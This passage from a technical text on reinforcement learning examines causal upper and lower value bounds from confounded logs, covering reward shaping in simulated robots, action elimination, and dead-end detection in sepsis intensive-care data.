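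Reboul and Halconruy chose these settings to bring out the advantage of the lower bound, and they are unusually favourable. Their method assumes that the learner knows the rewards. If only the last step gives a reward, and that reward is always between 0.9 and 1, then every state's value is between 0.9 and 1 whatever the transitions are. A learner could work out this narrow range from the reward table without any log. The experiments therefore confirm that a small range reduces exploration, but they don't show that the log was needed to find it.

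As calculated earlier, a log of 6,000 runs split across ten steps is too small for the bonus in the offline proof to improve much on the trivial bound. The reported gains therefore probably depend on the known rewards or on smaller constants than those in the proof.

### Keeping the log or discarding it

Envelope shaping discards the log once it has computed the bounds, and the online learner starts its counts at zero. An alternative is to add the logged transitions to the learner's initial counts. Reboul and Halconruy tested this method, Count-Initialized UCBVI, and found that it achieved lower regret than envelope shaping with a log of the same size.

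The running example shows what a learner loses by keeping only the upper bound and not the counts behind it. With 10,000 unconfounded decisions at each step, the log contains 2,000 tries of b, which give an upper limit of 0.927 on its mean reward. Suppose that new tries also average 0.9. A learner that keeps only the limit needs about 2,000 tries of its own before they give a lower one. By then, a learner that keeps the counts would have 4,000 observations and a limit of 0.919, which would have started falling with the first new try.

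Reboul and Halconruy discard the log mainly because its records may be confidential. Passing on only the bounds keeps individual records out of the online phase, but it isn't a formal privacy guarantee. The width of a bound still roughly indicates how often a state and action occurred in the log. Discarding the log also simplifies the proof, because the bounds are then independent of the new transitions and the learner can treat them as fixed numbers. The drawback is that the log must have broad coverage. Reboul and Halconruy note that methods that keep the log can often work with single-policy coverage.

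Confounding is a stronger reason not to add logged transitions to the learner's counts, because adding them assumes that they come from the same probabilities as the learner's own. Suppose that the doctor's hidden knowledge made b look better than it is, and that the true means are 0.55 for a and 0.5 for b, values consistent with the confounded log. With 2,000 logged tries of b averaging 0.9, the combined average for b stays above 0.55 for the first 14,000 new tries. A learner that starts with the causal bounds and fresh counts needs about 600 tries of b to bring its 95% upper limit below 0.55.

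## Learning the bound with neural networks in continuous control

The exact causal recursion needs a value for each state and a logged share for each action. These are easy to list for a clinic with two drugs. But a robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, and its action is a list of motor forces, so both vary continuously. Juliani and colleagues train neural networks to approximate the causal bound for simulated robots, then use the learned bound as a potential for an online learner.

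### Why the exact equation fails

The equation takes a maximum over all actions and another over all next states. With continuous states and actions, no program can list them all.

A better search wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the equation weights the logged results of an action by the share of the time the decision-maker chose it. When actions follow a continuous distribution, that share is zero for any exact action. Only the best-case part of the equation remains:

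$$\overline V(s) = r_{\max} + \gamma \max_{s'} \overline V(s')$$

Even with unlimited logged data and a perfect solver, the only solution is the trivial bound, r_max/(1 − γ), in every state.

Dividing the actions into ranges barely helps. With three motors and ten ranges for each, there are 1,000 combinations, and at least one has a share of 0.1% or less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound in every state is at least 99.9, compared with a trivial bound of 100. A much lower bound requires an extra assumption, such as a Lipschitz limit, or an approximation.

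### The algorithm

Juliani and colleagues' algorithm first fits two models to the log by maximum likelihood. The behaviour model takes a state and gives a Gaussian distribution over the actions the demonstrator might take. The state-change model takes a state and an action and gives a Gaussian distribution over the difference between the next state and the current one.

The algorithm then trains a value network V on logged transitions. For a transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it does the following:

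1. Sample other actions from the behaviour model and predict where each would lead.
2. Keep the action a′ whose predicted next state has the highest value.
3. Sample a state change Δ for a′ and compute the target

$$p(a\mid s)\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big] + p(a'\mid s)\big[\hat r_{\max}+\gamma V(s+\Delta)\big]$$

4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between V(s) and the target.

Here p is the density of the behaviour model and r̂_max is the largest reward in the log. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the values in the target, which makes training more stable. The algorithm also caps values at r̂_max/(1 − γ).

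The online learner is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains one network to estimate the values of actions and another to choose them. It receives the shaped reward

$$r' = r + c\,\big[\gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

where c is a scaling factor. Juliani and colleagues chose SAC over methods such as PPO, which usually add up rewards over several steps before an update, so that the intermediate potentials cancel.

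They found that shaping worked best with c at 1 or less. For the causal potential, they used 0.1 in four of the six simulated tasks and 0.001 in the other two:

| Simulated task | Scaling factor c |
|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot that hops | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs | 0.001 |
| Walker2D, a two-legged robot that walks | 0.1 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot that walks | 0.001 |
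| Adroit Door, a hand that opens a door | 0.1 |
| Adroit Relocate, a hand that moves a ball | 0.1 |

Scaling a potential gives another potential, so the optimal policies stay the same. But a tenth of an upper bound is usually not an upper bound, so the earlier argument for optimistic potentials no longer applies. The scaled potential can still guide learning through its differences between states.

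The listed settings also use a discount of 1 for the shaping term but 0.99 for SAC. Because of this mismatch, the potentials no longer cancel exactly, and each move earns an extra reward of 1% of the next state's scaled potential. This can change which policy is optimal, although the effect is probably small with these values of c.

### What each approximation does to the bound

None of the four main approximations preserves the proof.

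The exact equation takes the highest bound over actions, while the neural version averages the bounds of the actions in the log. In the running example, repeated forever with γ = 0.9, the upper bounds per step are 0.60 for a and 0.98 for b. Taking the maximum gives a total bound of 9.8. Averaging in the doctor's proportions gives 0.676 per step, or 6.76 in total, which can be too low because V* may be as high as 9.8. The 6.76 bound is valid only for a policy that chooses actions in those proportions without the doctor's hidden knowledge.

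Juliani and colleagues justify the average by assuming that the behaviour policy is competitive. This assumption isn't enough when the data are confounded, because a demonstrator may do well by using information that the learner lacks. For example, the competent walking robot never took the small step from a stable position that was best for the learner.

The shares β and 1 − β always add up to 1, but if densities replace these probabilities, their sum can be any positive number. A three-dimensional Gaussian has a peak density of about 63 when its standard deviation is 0.1 in each dimension, and about 0.06 when it is 1. Even changing the units of an action changes its density, and therefore the supposed bound.

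Suppose that every action always earns 0.5 and γ is 0.9, so V* is 5. If the two densities are 0.4 and 0.2, repeated updates converge to 0.65, which is below V*. If the densities add up to 1.2, each update multiplies differences between values by up to 1.08, so the proof that the updates converge no longer applies, and the values can grow until they reach the cap.

The exact equation allows an unchosen action to lead to the best state anywhere. The neural version replaces that state with a nearby one, which a state-change model predicts for one sampled action. This would be safe if the search covered every state that any action could lead to, but a few samples from a Gaussian don't guarantee that. The model also learns from the confounded log, so it may be wrong in exactly the cases where the demonstrator chose a different action.

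However, the exact bound for the walking robot was flat along part of the hallway. The approximation can give the learner more guidance there because its prediction depends on the robot's current position.

**The largest logged reward in place of a known limit.** A cap taken from the log can be too low, as the example of the untried drug showed, and so can the best-case reward in the target. A designer who knows the true limit can use it for both.

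Three of these approximations can only lower the result, but approximating the densities can raise or lower it. The value network also adds fitting errors, so the output may be above or below V*, and the calculation gives no way to tell which.

### Eighteen tasks with hidden sensors

Juliani and colleagues created confounding by removing one or more dimensions of the state, which the demonstrators had used in full, from the logs and from the online learner's observations. The logs came from the public Minari collection and contained between two and four million transitions per robot or hand.

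The theorem assumes that the hidden factor is drawn anew at each step, but in these tasks a hidden joint angle carries over to the next step. The theorem's guarantee therefore would not apply here, even with the exact equation.

The comparison included plain SAC and a recurrent version, whose networks retain information from earlier observations. Two other methods used shaping. One took its potential from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic offline method, and the other used T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. All methods used five random seeds except recurrent SAC, which used three. The scores below are each method's best average return divided by plain SAC's, then summarised over the 18 tasks.

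| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping with CQL | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shaping with T-REX | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent SAC | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Causal shaping | 1.29 | 1.09 |

Recurrent SAC has the highest mean because it did extremely well in a few tasks. With four velocity dimensions of the Hopper hidden, recurrent SAC had a return of 3,468, compared with 372 for plain SAC. But it did worse than plain SAC in 11 of the 18 tasks, including every Walker2D and Ant task.

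The mean score for causal shaping also depends heavily on that Hopper task, and falls from 1.29 to 1.14 without it. Causal shaping's return on the task was 1,442, almost four times that of plain SAC, but the standard deviation was 1,449.

Causal shaping had a higher return than plain SAC in 15 tasks, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With the Hopper's torso angle hidden, for example, the return was 2,252 with causal shaping and 2,073 with plain SAC, with standard deviations of 1,081 and 1,424. If these deviations describe the spread across seeds, the improvement exceeds two standard errors in only five tasks, and in one of those it is 2%.

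Causal shaping showed the clearest improvement when the Hopper's leg joint was hidden, reaching 3,582 (standard deviation 37) compared with 3,283 (standard deviation 127) for plain SAC.

The gap between the methods also depends on whether one compares their best returns or their returns at the end of training. With Walker2D's forward velocity hidden, the best returns were 4,295 for causal shaping and 3,640 for plain SAC, but at the end of training they were 3,632 and 3,580. In the door task, the best returns were similar, but plain SAC's later fell to 71 while causal shaping still averaged 1,289.

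Tuning the scaling factor c gives the shaped methods another advantage over plain SAC, which has no such setting. The experimenters tried four values of c and kept the one that performed best for each robot or hand.

### Where shaping did not help

Causal shaping made almost no difference when all four of the Hopper's position dimensions were hidden. The return was 305, compared with 304 for plain SAC and about 3,500 for a learner that could see the full state. With one HalfCheetah angle hidden, the returns were 2,055 with shaping, 2,013 with plain SAC and 7,957 with recurrent SAC. Earlier observations evidently contained useful information about the missing angle, and a shaping potential doesn't give the learner the memory it needs to use them.

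The small scaling factor may also explain why shaping had so little effect on HalfCheetah. The cap limits V to 100 times the largest logged reward, so with c = 0.001 the scaled potential can't exceed a tenth of that reward.

For Ant, causal shaping helped slightly when the forward velocity was hidden but lowered the return from 3,750 to 2,963 when an angular velocity was hidden. Juliani and colleagues suggest that the angular velocity affected the reward less, so there was less confounding to correct.

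A conditional independence test on the Hopper checked this explanation by measuring how strongly a hidden dimension is related to the remaining reward once the visible state and action are known. The gain from shaping was generally larger when this dependence was stronger, except when the missing dimensions were essential to the task.

This is weak evidence that shaping corrects confounding. The comparison covers only a few sets of dimensions on one robot, and a hidden dimension can matter simply because the learner needs it to balance. A better test would keep the online task the same but use logs from demonstrators that also couldn't see the hidden dimension. If the advantage came from correcting confounding, it should shrink with those logs.

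Potentials trained only on expert data worked best, although those trained on simple or medium-quality data still improved on plain SAC. Training on all three datasets together gave results close to those from expert data alone, but learning was slightly slower. Averaging over logged actions may partly explain these differences, since it makes the potential reflect what the demonstrators usually did.

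### Testing the output as a bound

Higher returns show that a potential is useful, but a potential can be useful without being an upper bound. The experiments don't compare the learned values with V* or with the discounted returns of good policies.

With a simulator, an experimenter could partly check the bound by running a trained policy many times from states that look the same to the learner and averaging its discounted returns. If the average is clearly above the network's value for those states, the value is not an upper bound for policies with the same observations. The returns and the value must be on the same reward scale, because the offline training normalised rewards around their mean. Passing the check wouldn't prove the bound, since a better policy might exist.

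The comparison with CQL doesn't isolate the effect of confounding either. CQL is pessimistic by design, so its potential differs from the causal one in optimism as well as in how it handles hidden factors.

### Neural versions of the lower bound

Discrete actions avoid the problem with densities. For Atari games, Li and colleagues train a network to estimate the causal lower bound, using each logged transition to update the estimate for every available action. The chosen action gets the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Every other action gets the smallest possible reward plus the discounted value of the worst sampled state. Over many transitions, each action receives the two kinds of update in proportion to how often it was and wasn't chosen, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate those frequencies separately.

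The same updates could produce an upper bound by using the largest reward and the best state. Sampling would still be a weakness, because the best sampled state may have a lower value than the best state overall.

Continuous actions need something else. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a discriminator, a network that estimates whether an action came from the demonstrator or from the new policy. Its output D lies between 0 and 1. They also train several value networks, called critics, and score an action by

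$$D(s,a)\,\overline Q(s,a) + \big(1-D(s,a)\big)\min_i Q_i(s,a)$$

where Q̄ here means the average of the critics. The two weights always add up to 1, unlike the densities in the upper-bound method.

However, the lowest critic only approximates the worst possible outcome and, unlike the theorem's bound, isn't guaranteed to be a valid lower bound. All the critics learn from the same confounded log with the ordinary Bellman update. If a hidden factor makes all their estimates too high, taking the minimum doesn't correct the error.

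On 25 robot-arm tasks with camera images and four seeds per task, the method's average success rate was about 1.2 times what it was without the causal changes. Li and colleagues tried two, four and six critics, mainly on a single task, and found that fewer generally worked better, perhaps because the minimum over many critics is too pessimistic. The number of critics therefore has to be tuned, whereas the exact bound depends only on the log and the reward limits.

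## Forbidding actions whose best possible outcome is too poor

Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so it can't permanently keep a learner away from a bad action. To do that, a designer has to remove the action, and an upper bound can justify removing it.

Suppose a clinic requires an average total reward of at least c. If the upper bound on Q*(s, a) is below c, then for every policy π

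$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;Q^*(s,a)\;\le\;\overline Q(s,a)\;<\;c$$

In the running example with possible confounding, an unlimited log was enough to establish that no policy starting with drug a can average more than 1.58 over two steps. A clinic that requires an average of at least 1.6 can therefore forbid a as the first choice without finding out what the doctor knew, because no later decisions can raise the average to 1.6.

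The upper bound for starting with b is 1.96, but b may still be unacceptable, because on the same data "always b" could be worth as little as 0.36. A high upper bound may reflect only a lack of data, and an untried action gets the highest bound. If the clinic required a value of 1.97, the rule would forbid both drugs, which would prove that no policy can meet the requirement.

An invalid upper bound can make a learner permanently forbid the best action, because the learner then never collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the learner instead overrates an action, trying it will correct the error.

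### Action elimination

Without a fixed requirement, the other actions can set the standard. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, credit MacQueen (1966) with this idea for processes whose probabilities are known, and they extend it to learning from samples. Their rule drops action a in state s if

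$$\overline Q(s,a)\;<\;\max_{a'}\underline Q(s,a')$$

where the underlined Q is a lower bound. If all the bounds are valid, the rule never drops an optimal action. The upper bound of an optimal action is at least V*(s), and no lower bound in that state can exceed V*(s).

The table applies the rule to a one-step version of the running example. The first two rows use separate 95% Hoeffding limits.

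| Log | Upper limit for a | Lower limit for b | Result for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 decisions, no confounding | 0.637 | 0.626 | Stays |
| 10,000 decisions, no confounding | 0.514 | 0.873 | Goes |
| Unlimited, possible confounding | 0.60 | 0.18 | Stays |

With 100 decisions, the limits overlap by only 0.011. About 106 decisions with the same proportions and means would be enough to eliminate a, or about 130 if both limits must hold together with 95% confidence. Even-Dar and colleagues show that the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between an action's mean and the best action's mean, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

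Their learner keeps sampling and checks the rule after every step, so its error bars are wider to allow for all those checks. Someone with a fixed log checks once and can use narrower ones. But an offline learner may have to stop with several actions left, whereas an online learner can keep trying them until only one remains.

Even-Dar and colleagues also give a stopping condition for the discounted case. If the gap between the upper and lower bounds is below ε(1 − γ)/2 for every surviving action, the policy that picks the action with the highest lower bound loses at most ε compared with the optimal policy. When γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, each gap has to be below 0.005. Few logs will be that informative, but an offline learner can use the same condition to check whether a log is good enough.

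Eliminating an action saves the learner from wasting tries on it. In simulations, Even-Dar and colleagues found that elimination made learning considerably faster than ordinary Q-learning with occasional random actions. Elimination doesn't lower the upper bound on V*, because that bound is the maximum of the actions' upper bounds, and the eliminated action's upper bound was already below another action's lower bound.

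### Why a confounded log never eliminates an action by comparison

More data would not change the last row of the table, and the reason is general. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the decision-maker chose a with probability β(a) and b with probability β(b). Manski's upper bound for a assumes a reward of 1 for the unseen part, so it is at least 1 − β(a). The lower bound for b assumes 0 for its unseen part, so it is at most β(b). Since the two shares add up to at most 1,

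$$\underline r(b)\;\le\;\beta(b)\;\le\;1-\beta(a)\;\le\;\overline r(a)$$

If the confounding can be arbitrarily strong, we can never use a single log to rule out an action by comparing it with another, whatever the outcomes were. The same argument applies over several steps when both bounds come from the causal recursion.

A fixed requirement avoids this problem, as in the example of the clinic that requires 1.6. A second source of data can also help. If another clinic gave b to all of its patients, who were of the same kind, and averaged 0.9, the true mean of b would be 0.9, and the limit of 0.60 for a would be enough to eliminate a.

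### Choosing among the actions that remain

Action elimination leaves open which of the surviving actions to take. Hong and colleagues suggest a rule that uses the lower bound to decide which actions are acceptable and the upper bound to choose among them. In each state, it picks

$$\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal A_\ell}\overline Q(s,a),\qquad \mathcal A_\ell=\Big\{a:\ \underline Q(s,a)\ge\beta\max_{a'}\underline Q(s,a')\Big\}$$

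where β is now a setting that the designer chooses. Suppose there are three actions:

| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 6 |
| Y | 4 | 9 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |

Action elimination keeps all three actions, because every upper bound is above 5. A purely pessimistic learner picks X, and a purely optimistic one picks Z. With β at 0.7, an action needs a lower bound of at least 3.5, so Hong and colleagues' rule rejects Z and picks Y. Choosing Y over X loses at most 2, the difference between X's upper bound and Y's lower bound.

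This limit applies to a single decision followed by the best possible ones. If the learner uses the rule at every step, the losses can compound. When the only reward comes at the end, each step may cut the guaranteed value by 30%, leaving about 3% after ten steps. The rule also requires positive values. If the best lower bound is −1 and β is 0.5, the threshold is −0.5 and no action qualifies.

Hong and colleagues prove results only for their lower bounds, but they tested a version of their method with both bounds on five Atari games. The learner first trained on 1% of a large log and then played the games itself. Its score in Asterix rose from 25.9 to 159.5, on a scale where a standard earlier player scores 100, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) rose from 18.6 to 52.7. It had the highest final score in four of the five games. This is good evidence that upper bounds help a learner that can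 still explore, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this rule from the rest of the method.

### Dead-ends

Some outcomes are unacceptable regardless of how they compare with the alternatives. A dead-end is a state from which such an outcome is certain, whatever actions follow. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea for learners that explore. These learners can spend a long time in a dead-end before the run ends, so they may fail to identify the earlier action that led there.

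Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, adapt the idea to fixed logs. They replace the usual reward with a reward of −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else, without discounting. A run's total is then −1 if it ends badly and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is minus its probability of a bad ending. The optimal value Q_D*(s, a) is minus the lowest probability that any policy can achieve after action a. Therefore

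$$1+Q_D^*(s,a)=\text{the highest chance of a good ending after }a$$

The formula holds only if every run ends in either success or failure. Otherwise, a policy that loops forever would count as a success.

A state is a dead-end exactly when Q_D* is −1 for every action. For less extreme cases, Fatemi and colleagues limit how often a policy π may choose each action:

$$\pi(s,a)\;\le\;1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

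If an action's best chance of a good ending is 30%, the policy may choose it with probability at most 30%. This cap follows from a requirement called treatment security. If an action leads immediately to a bad ending or a dead-end with probability at least λ, the policy must choose it with probability at most 1 − λ.

The proof applies the Bellman equation to the four kinds of next state. A bad ending contributes −1 and a good ending contributes 0. A dead-end also contributes −1, because a bad ending is certain from there. Any other state contributes minus the lowest probability of a bad ending from that state. Adding these up gives

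$$-Q_D^*(s,a)=F_D(s,a)+P_D(s,a)+M_D(s,a)$$

where F_D is the probability of an immediate bad ending, P_D is the probability of moving to a dead-end, and M_D is the probability that things go wrong later despite the best decisions. Since M_D can't be negative, an action with F_D + P_D ≥ λ has 1 + Q_D* ≤ 1 − λ, and the cap meets the requirement.

For example, suppose a treatment kills 10% of patients at once and puts 50% in a dead-end. The other 40% reach states where the best care still fails a quarter of the time. Then M_D is 10%, Q_D* is −0.7, and the cap is 30%, whereas the security requirement alone would allow 40%.

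The cap is a modest restriction. If one treatment has a best chance of 50% and another always works, the cap still lets a policy choose the worse treatment half the time, in which case a quarter of patients would die unnecessarily. The caps can also be impossible to meet. If the only two treatments each have a best chance of 30%, their caps add up to 60%, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 100%. In a dead-end, every cap is 0. The caps are therefore better for flagging treatments for a doctor than for defining a complete policy.

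### Errors in the estimate

A log gives only an estimate, Q_D, of Q_D*. If the true value for a treatment is −0.7, an estimate of −0.4 raises the cap from 30% to 60%, and the policy may choose a dangerous treatment too often. An estimate of −0.9 lowers the cap to 10%, which still meets the security requirement, but the learner may warn against treatments that were worth trying.

An upper bound on Q_D* therefore supports a claim that a particular treatment is bad. If even the upper bound allows only a 5% chance of a good ending, a warning is justified. But treatments without a warning may be just as bad. By contrast, a cap computed from a lower bound is always strict enough, but some warnings based on that bound will be false.

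Fatemi and colleagues prove that the security requirement still holds when the value estimates contain errors, provided they meet three conditions. The estimate must be −1 in every dead-end, must never be positive, and elsewhere must be at most its own Bellman update. The last condition is the Bellman inequality in reverse, and it holds for the true value of any fixed policy. Any lower bound on Q_D* also works, since 1 + Q_D is then at most 1 + Q_D*. If the estimates in dead-ends are −0.8 instead of −1, the guarantee weakens. An action that leads to disaster with probability 80% may then be chosen with probability up to 36% instead of 20%.

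The trade-off is clearest for treatments that never appear in the log. A table that starts every estimate at 0 leaves an untried treatment with a cap of 100%, the trivial upper bound, while a table that starts at −1 keeps it forbidden. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that starting at −1 increases false alarms, because every unseen pair looks like a dead-end. But it also makes the cap valid from the start, so learning only has to remove unnecessary warnings. They argue that this makes finding treatments to avoid a much smaller problem than finding the best treatment.

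Proving that a state is a dead-end is much harder than proving that one treatment is bad, because the proof has to cover every treatment. If doctors never tried one of the options in that state, it might have worked. Even a treatment with many recorded failures keeps some chance of success. After 59 deaths in 59 independent, unconfounded cases, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still just under 5%. (A Hoeffding error bar would need about 600 cases to get that low.)

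Confounding makes it almost impossible to prove that an action's best possible outcome is too poor. With 25 possible treatments, at least one accounts for 4% or less of the logged choices. At the last decision before the outcome, Manski's upper bound on that treatment's chance of success is at least 96%, even if every patient in the log died.

### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues tested their method, Dead-end Discovery (DeD), on data from patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour period, the log held 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

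A recurrent network first summarised each patient's history as a state. Two other networks then estimated the value of each treatment, one using the reward of −1 for death and the other a reward of +1 for recovery. Their optimal values are Q_D* and Q_R*, and Q_R* is the highest achievable chance of recovery. If every run ends in death or recovery, Q_R* equals 1 + Q_D*, so the recovery network is redundant in theory, but in practice it helps check for errors in the death network.

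The method raised a red flag when the estimated Q_D was at most −0.25 and the estimated Q_R was at most 0.75. Both thresholds correspond to a best chance of recovery of 75%, so a red flag could be raised when death was far from certain. The thresholds for a less serious yellow flag correspond to 85%. To flag a whole state, Fatemi and colleagues compared the thresholds with the median over treatments instead of the maximum, because the maximum is more sensitive to extreme errors. But whether a state is a dead-end depends on its best treatment, and a state with a low median could still have one treatment that works.

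On 2,942 patients held out for testing, of whom 282 died, they report the following results:

- 24 hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.
- Up to 48 hours before death, it identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already on an unavoidable path to death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.
- 32.6% of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

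These large differences show that the estimates contain information about risk. But far more patients survived than died, so even low false positive rates produce a noticeable number of false alarms. If the 2.7% and 0.2% apply to all the test patients, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived. Those five were false alarms, because a patient who survives cannot have been in a dead-end.

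Fatemi and colleagues compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died to see what happened around the first flag. The two groups had similar estimates and clinical scores beforehand. The estimates fell 4 to 8 hours before the flag, at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Afterwards, the estimates recovered for the survivors and collapsed for the patients who died. The treatments given also had lower estimated values than the best five of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead-ends.

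Confounding could also explain this. Doctors give more fluid and stronger drugs to patients who are getting worse, and they may notice signs that the database doesn't record. Those treatments would then come before death more often even if they were the best available. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the groups didn't differ inherently because they were similar beforehand, but they could still have differed in ways the hospital didn't record.

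A related problem is how the log records death. The final entry for a patient who died can come hours or days before biological death, and it may mark when doctors disconnected equipment or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors withdrew care because they thought a case was hopeless, the log can't show whether they were right.

The estimates also lack error bars and may be above or below Q_D*. Double DQN, the standard method used to train the networks, often overestimates the values of rarely seen actions, while the extra samples of final transitions before death lower the estimates. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review its warnings. They say doctors should not interpret even a red flag as a mathematical dead-end, and should never withhold treatment based on the flags alone.

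### A more cautious version

The natural worry about DeD is that it warns too late. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average outcome with the average of the worst cases. Their measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. It can't exceed the ordinary mean, so the new cap

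$$\pi(s,a)\;\le\;1+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z_D(s,a)\big)$$

is at least as strict as the old one. Here Z_D is the random total reward, whose mean is Q_D. They estimate its distribution with a neural network, and add the CQL penalty to keep the values of unfamiliar treatments low.

In the exact case, we can easily calculate how much stricter the cap becomes. The total reward is either −1 or 0, so its distribution depends only on p, the probability of a bad ending. The mean over the worst fraction α of outcomes is −1 if p is at least α, and −p/α otherwise. With α at 0.1, a treatment with a 5% risk of death gets a cap of 50% instead of 95%, and any treatment with a risk of 10% or more is forbidden.

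In a dangerous illness, that could rule out every treatment. The calculation also means that exact CVaR depends only on p, so it can't rank treatments any better than p does. It only changes the threshold for an alarm. Any improvement in telling patients apart must come from how the networks learn from limited data.

The experiment supports this reading. Killian and colleagues used 6,188 patients with sepsis from a newer database, MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died, with hourly measurements. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random flags and 1 for flags that separate the two groups perfectly:

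| Method | No CQL penalty | With CQL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome (DeD) | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Full distribution with CVaR | 0.774 | 0.791 |

The full method raised the score from 0.66 to 0.79. Adding only the penalty to the original DeD gave more than four fifths of that improvement, and switching only to the full distribution with CVaR gave slightly more, so combining the two changes adds little.

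The new method also gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. Killian and colleagues report that it was similarly early for patients who died and patients who survived, so part of the gain probably comes from a more sensitive alarm. Whether the added sensitivity is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms do, and a hospital can adjust the balance through α and the thresholds. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments and say that the method needs more validation before anyone uses it in practice.

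### Blocking actions during later learning

A learner that can still act can use the same idea to block some of its own actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a task policy to pursue reward and a recovery policy only to avoid failure, both in simulated control tasks. A value network, trained beforehand on a log, estimates the discounted chance of failure if the recovery policy takes over after an action. If that chance is too high, the recovery policy's action replaces the task policy's.

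An earlier method, Recovery RL, scores each action by how safe it would be to follow the task policy afterwards. Early in training, the task policy performs poorly, so almost any action can look dangerous. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a learner driver who has left a narrow road a few times and decides that narrow roads are too dangerous to practise on. With an expert ready to take over, the learner can keep practising. Scoring actions by the risk under the best available recovery forbids fewer of them, because that risk is never higher than the risk under the task policy.

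The veto provably keeps the learner out of dead-ends if the process has no randomness, failure follows within H steps of entering a dead-end, and the estimates are exact. An action that leads to a dead-end then has an estimated cost of at least γ^H, where γ is the discount for safety. An action that leads to a safe state has a cost of 0, so a threshold of γ^H separates the two kinds of action.

This argument does not hold when outcomes are random. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the threshold is 0.35. An action that fails immediately 20% of the time and is otherwise safe has a cost of only 0.18, so the veto never blocks it.

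To avoid overrating unfamiliar actions, Zhang and colleagues estimate how safe a state is using only logged actions. A state may therefore look like a dead-end because nobody tried the action that would have led to safety. When every logged action looks unsafe, their recovery policy can still choose one outside the log. They reason that an unknown action, which might be safe, is better than one that is certain to fail.

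## Which bounds can guarantee that a policy is safe

Forbidding actions whose best case is too poor doesn't make the remaining actions safe. An action can have an excellent best case and still cause harm under the policy that someone actually uses. What a designer may conclude depends on which quantity the bound limits:

| Bound after an action, or for a policy | Condition | What the designer may do |
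|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the best chance of a safe outcome | Below the required chance | Forbid the action, since no later decisions can make it safe enough |
| Lower bound on the best chance of a safe outcome | At least the required chance | Allow the action if a suitable policy takes over afterwards |
| Upper bound on the greatest harm any policy could cause | At most the limit | Allow the action, whatever follows |
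| Upper bound on one policy's harm | At most the limit | Use that policy, but no other |

### Bounding the harm of every policy

An upper-bound recursion can limit harm if harm takes the place of reward. Suppose that each step causes harm between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a patient has a serious side effect. Let D*(s, a), the counterpart of Q*, be the greatest expected total harm after action a. For every policy π,

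$$D^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;D^*(s,a)\;\le\;\overline D(s,a)$$

If the upper bound is within the limit, the action is safe whatever decisions follow it. An action that passes at the first step therefore needs no further checks.

This is a deduction from the earlier proofs about reward, which carry over because they require only a known range for each step's reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a similar rule for processes with known probabilities. The rule uses the lowest probability of meeting a safety requirement after an action, which corresponds to the worst possible policy.

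A one-step example shows how much confounding matters. Suppose the doctor used drug a 80 times and it caused harm 4 times, the doctor used drug b 20 times and it caused no harm, and the clinic accepts an expected harm of at most 0.2. The limits below use separate 95% Hoeffding error bars where the log is finite.

| Choice | 100 decisions, no confounding | Unlimited log, possible confounding | 100 decisions, possible confounding |
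|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.187 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Always b | 0.274 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Leave the doctor in charge | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Treatment a passes the safety test only if we can rule out confounding. Otherwise it fails even with unlimited logged data, because a might have harmed every patient who got b if they had received a instead. The overall harm rate of a could then be as high as 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24.

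Drug b fails in every column despite its perfect record. Without confounding, it fails partly because the Hoeffding formula is loose. An exact binomial calculation gives limits of 0.11 for a and 0.14 for b, so both would pass.

When the logged data are confounded, no valid upper bound on harm can be lower than 1 minus the action's share of the logged choices, as with rewards. Only an action with a share of at least 80% can therefore meet a limit of 0.2. If the doctor had split the choices evenly between the two drugs, each drug's bound would be at least 0.5, so neither would meet the limit even if no patient had ever been harmed.

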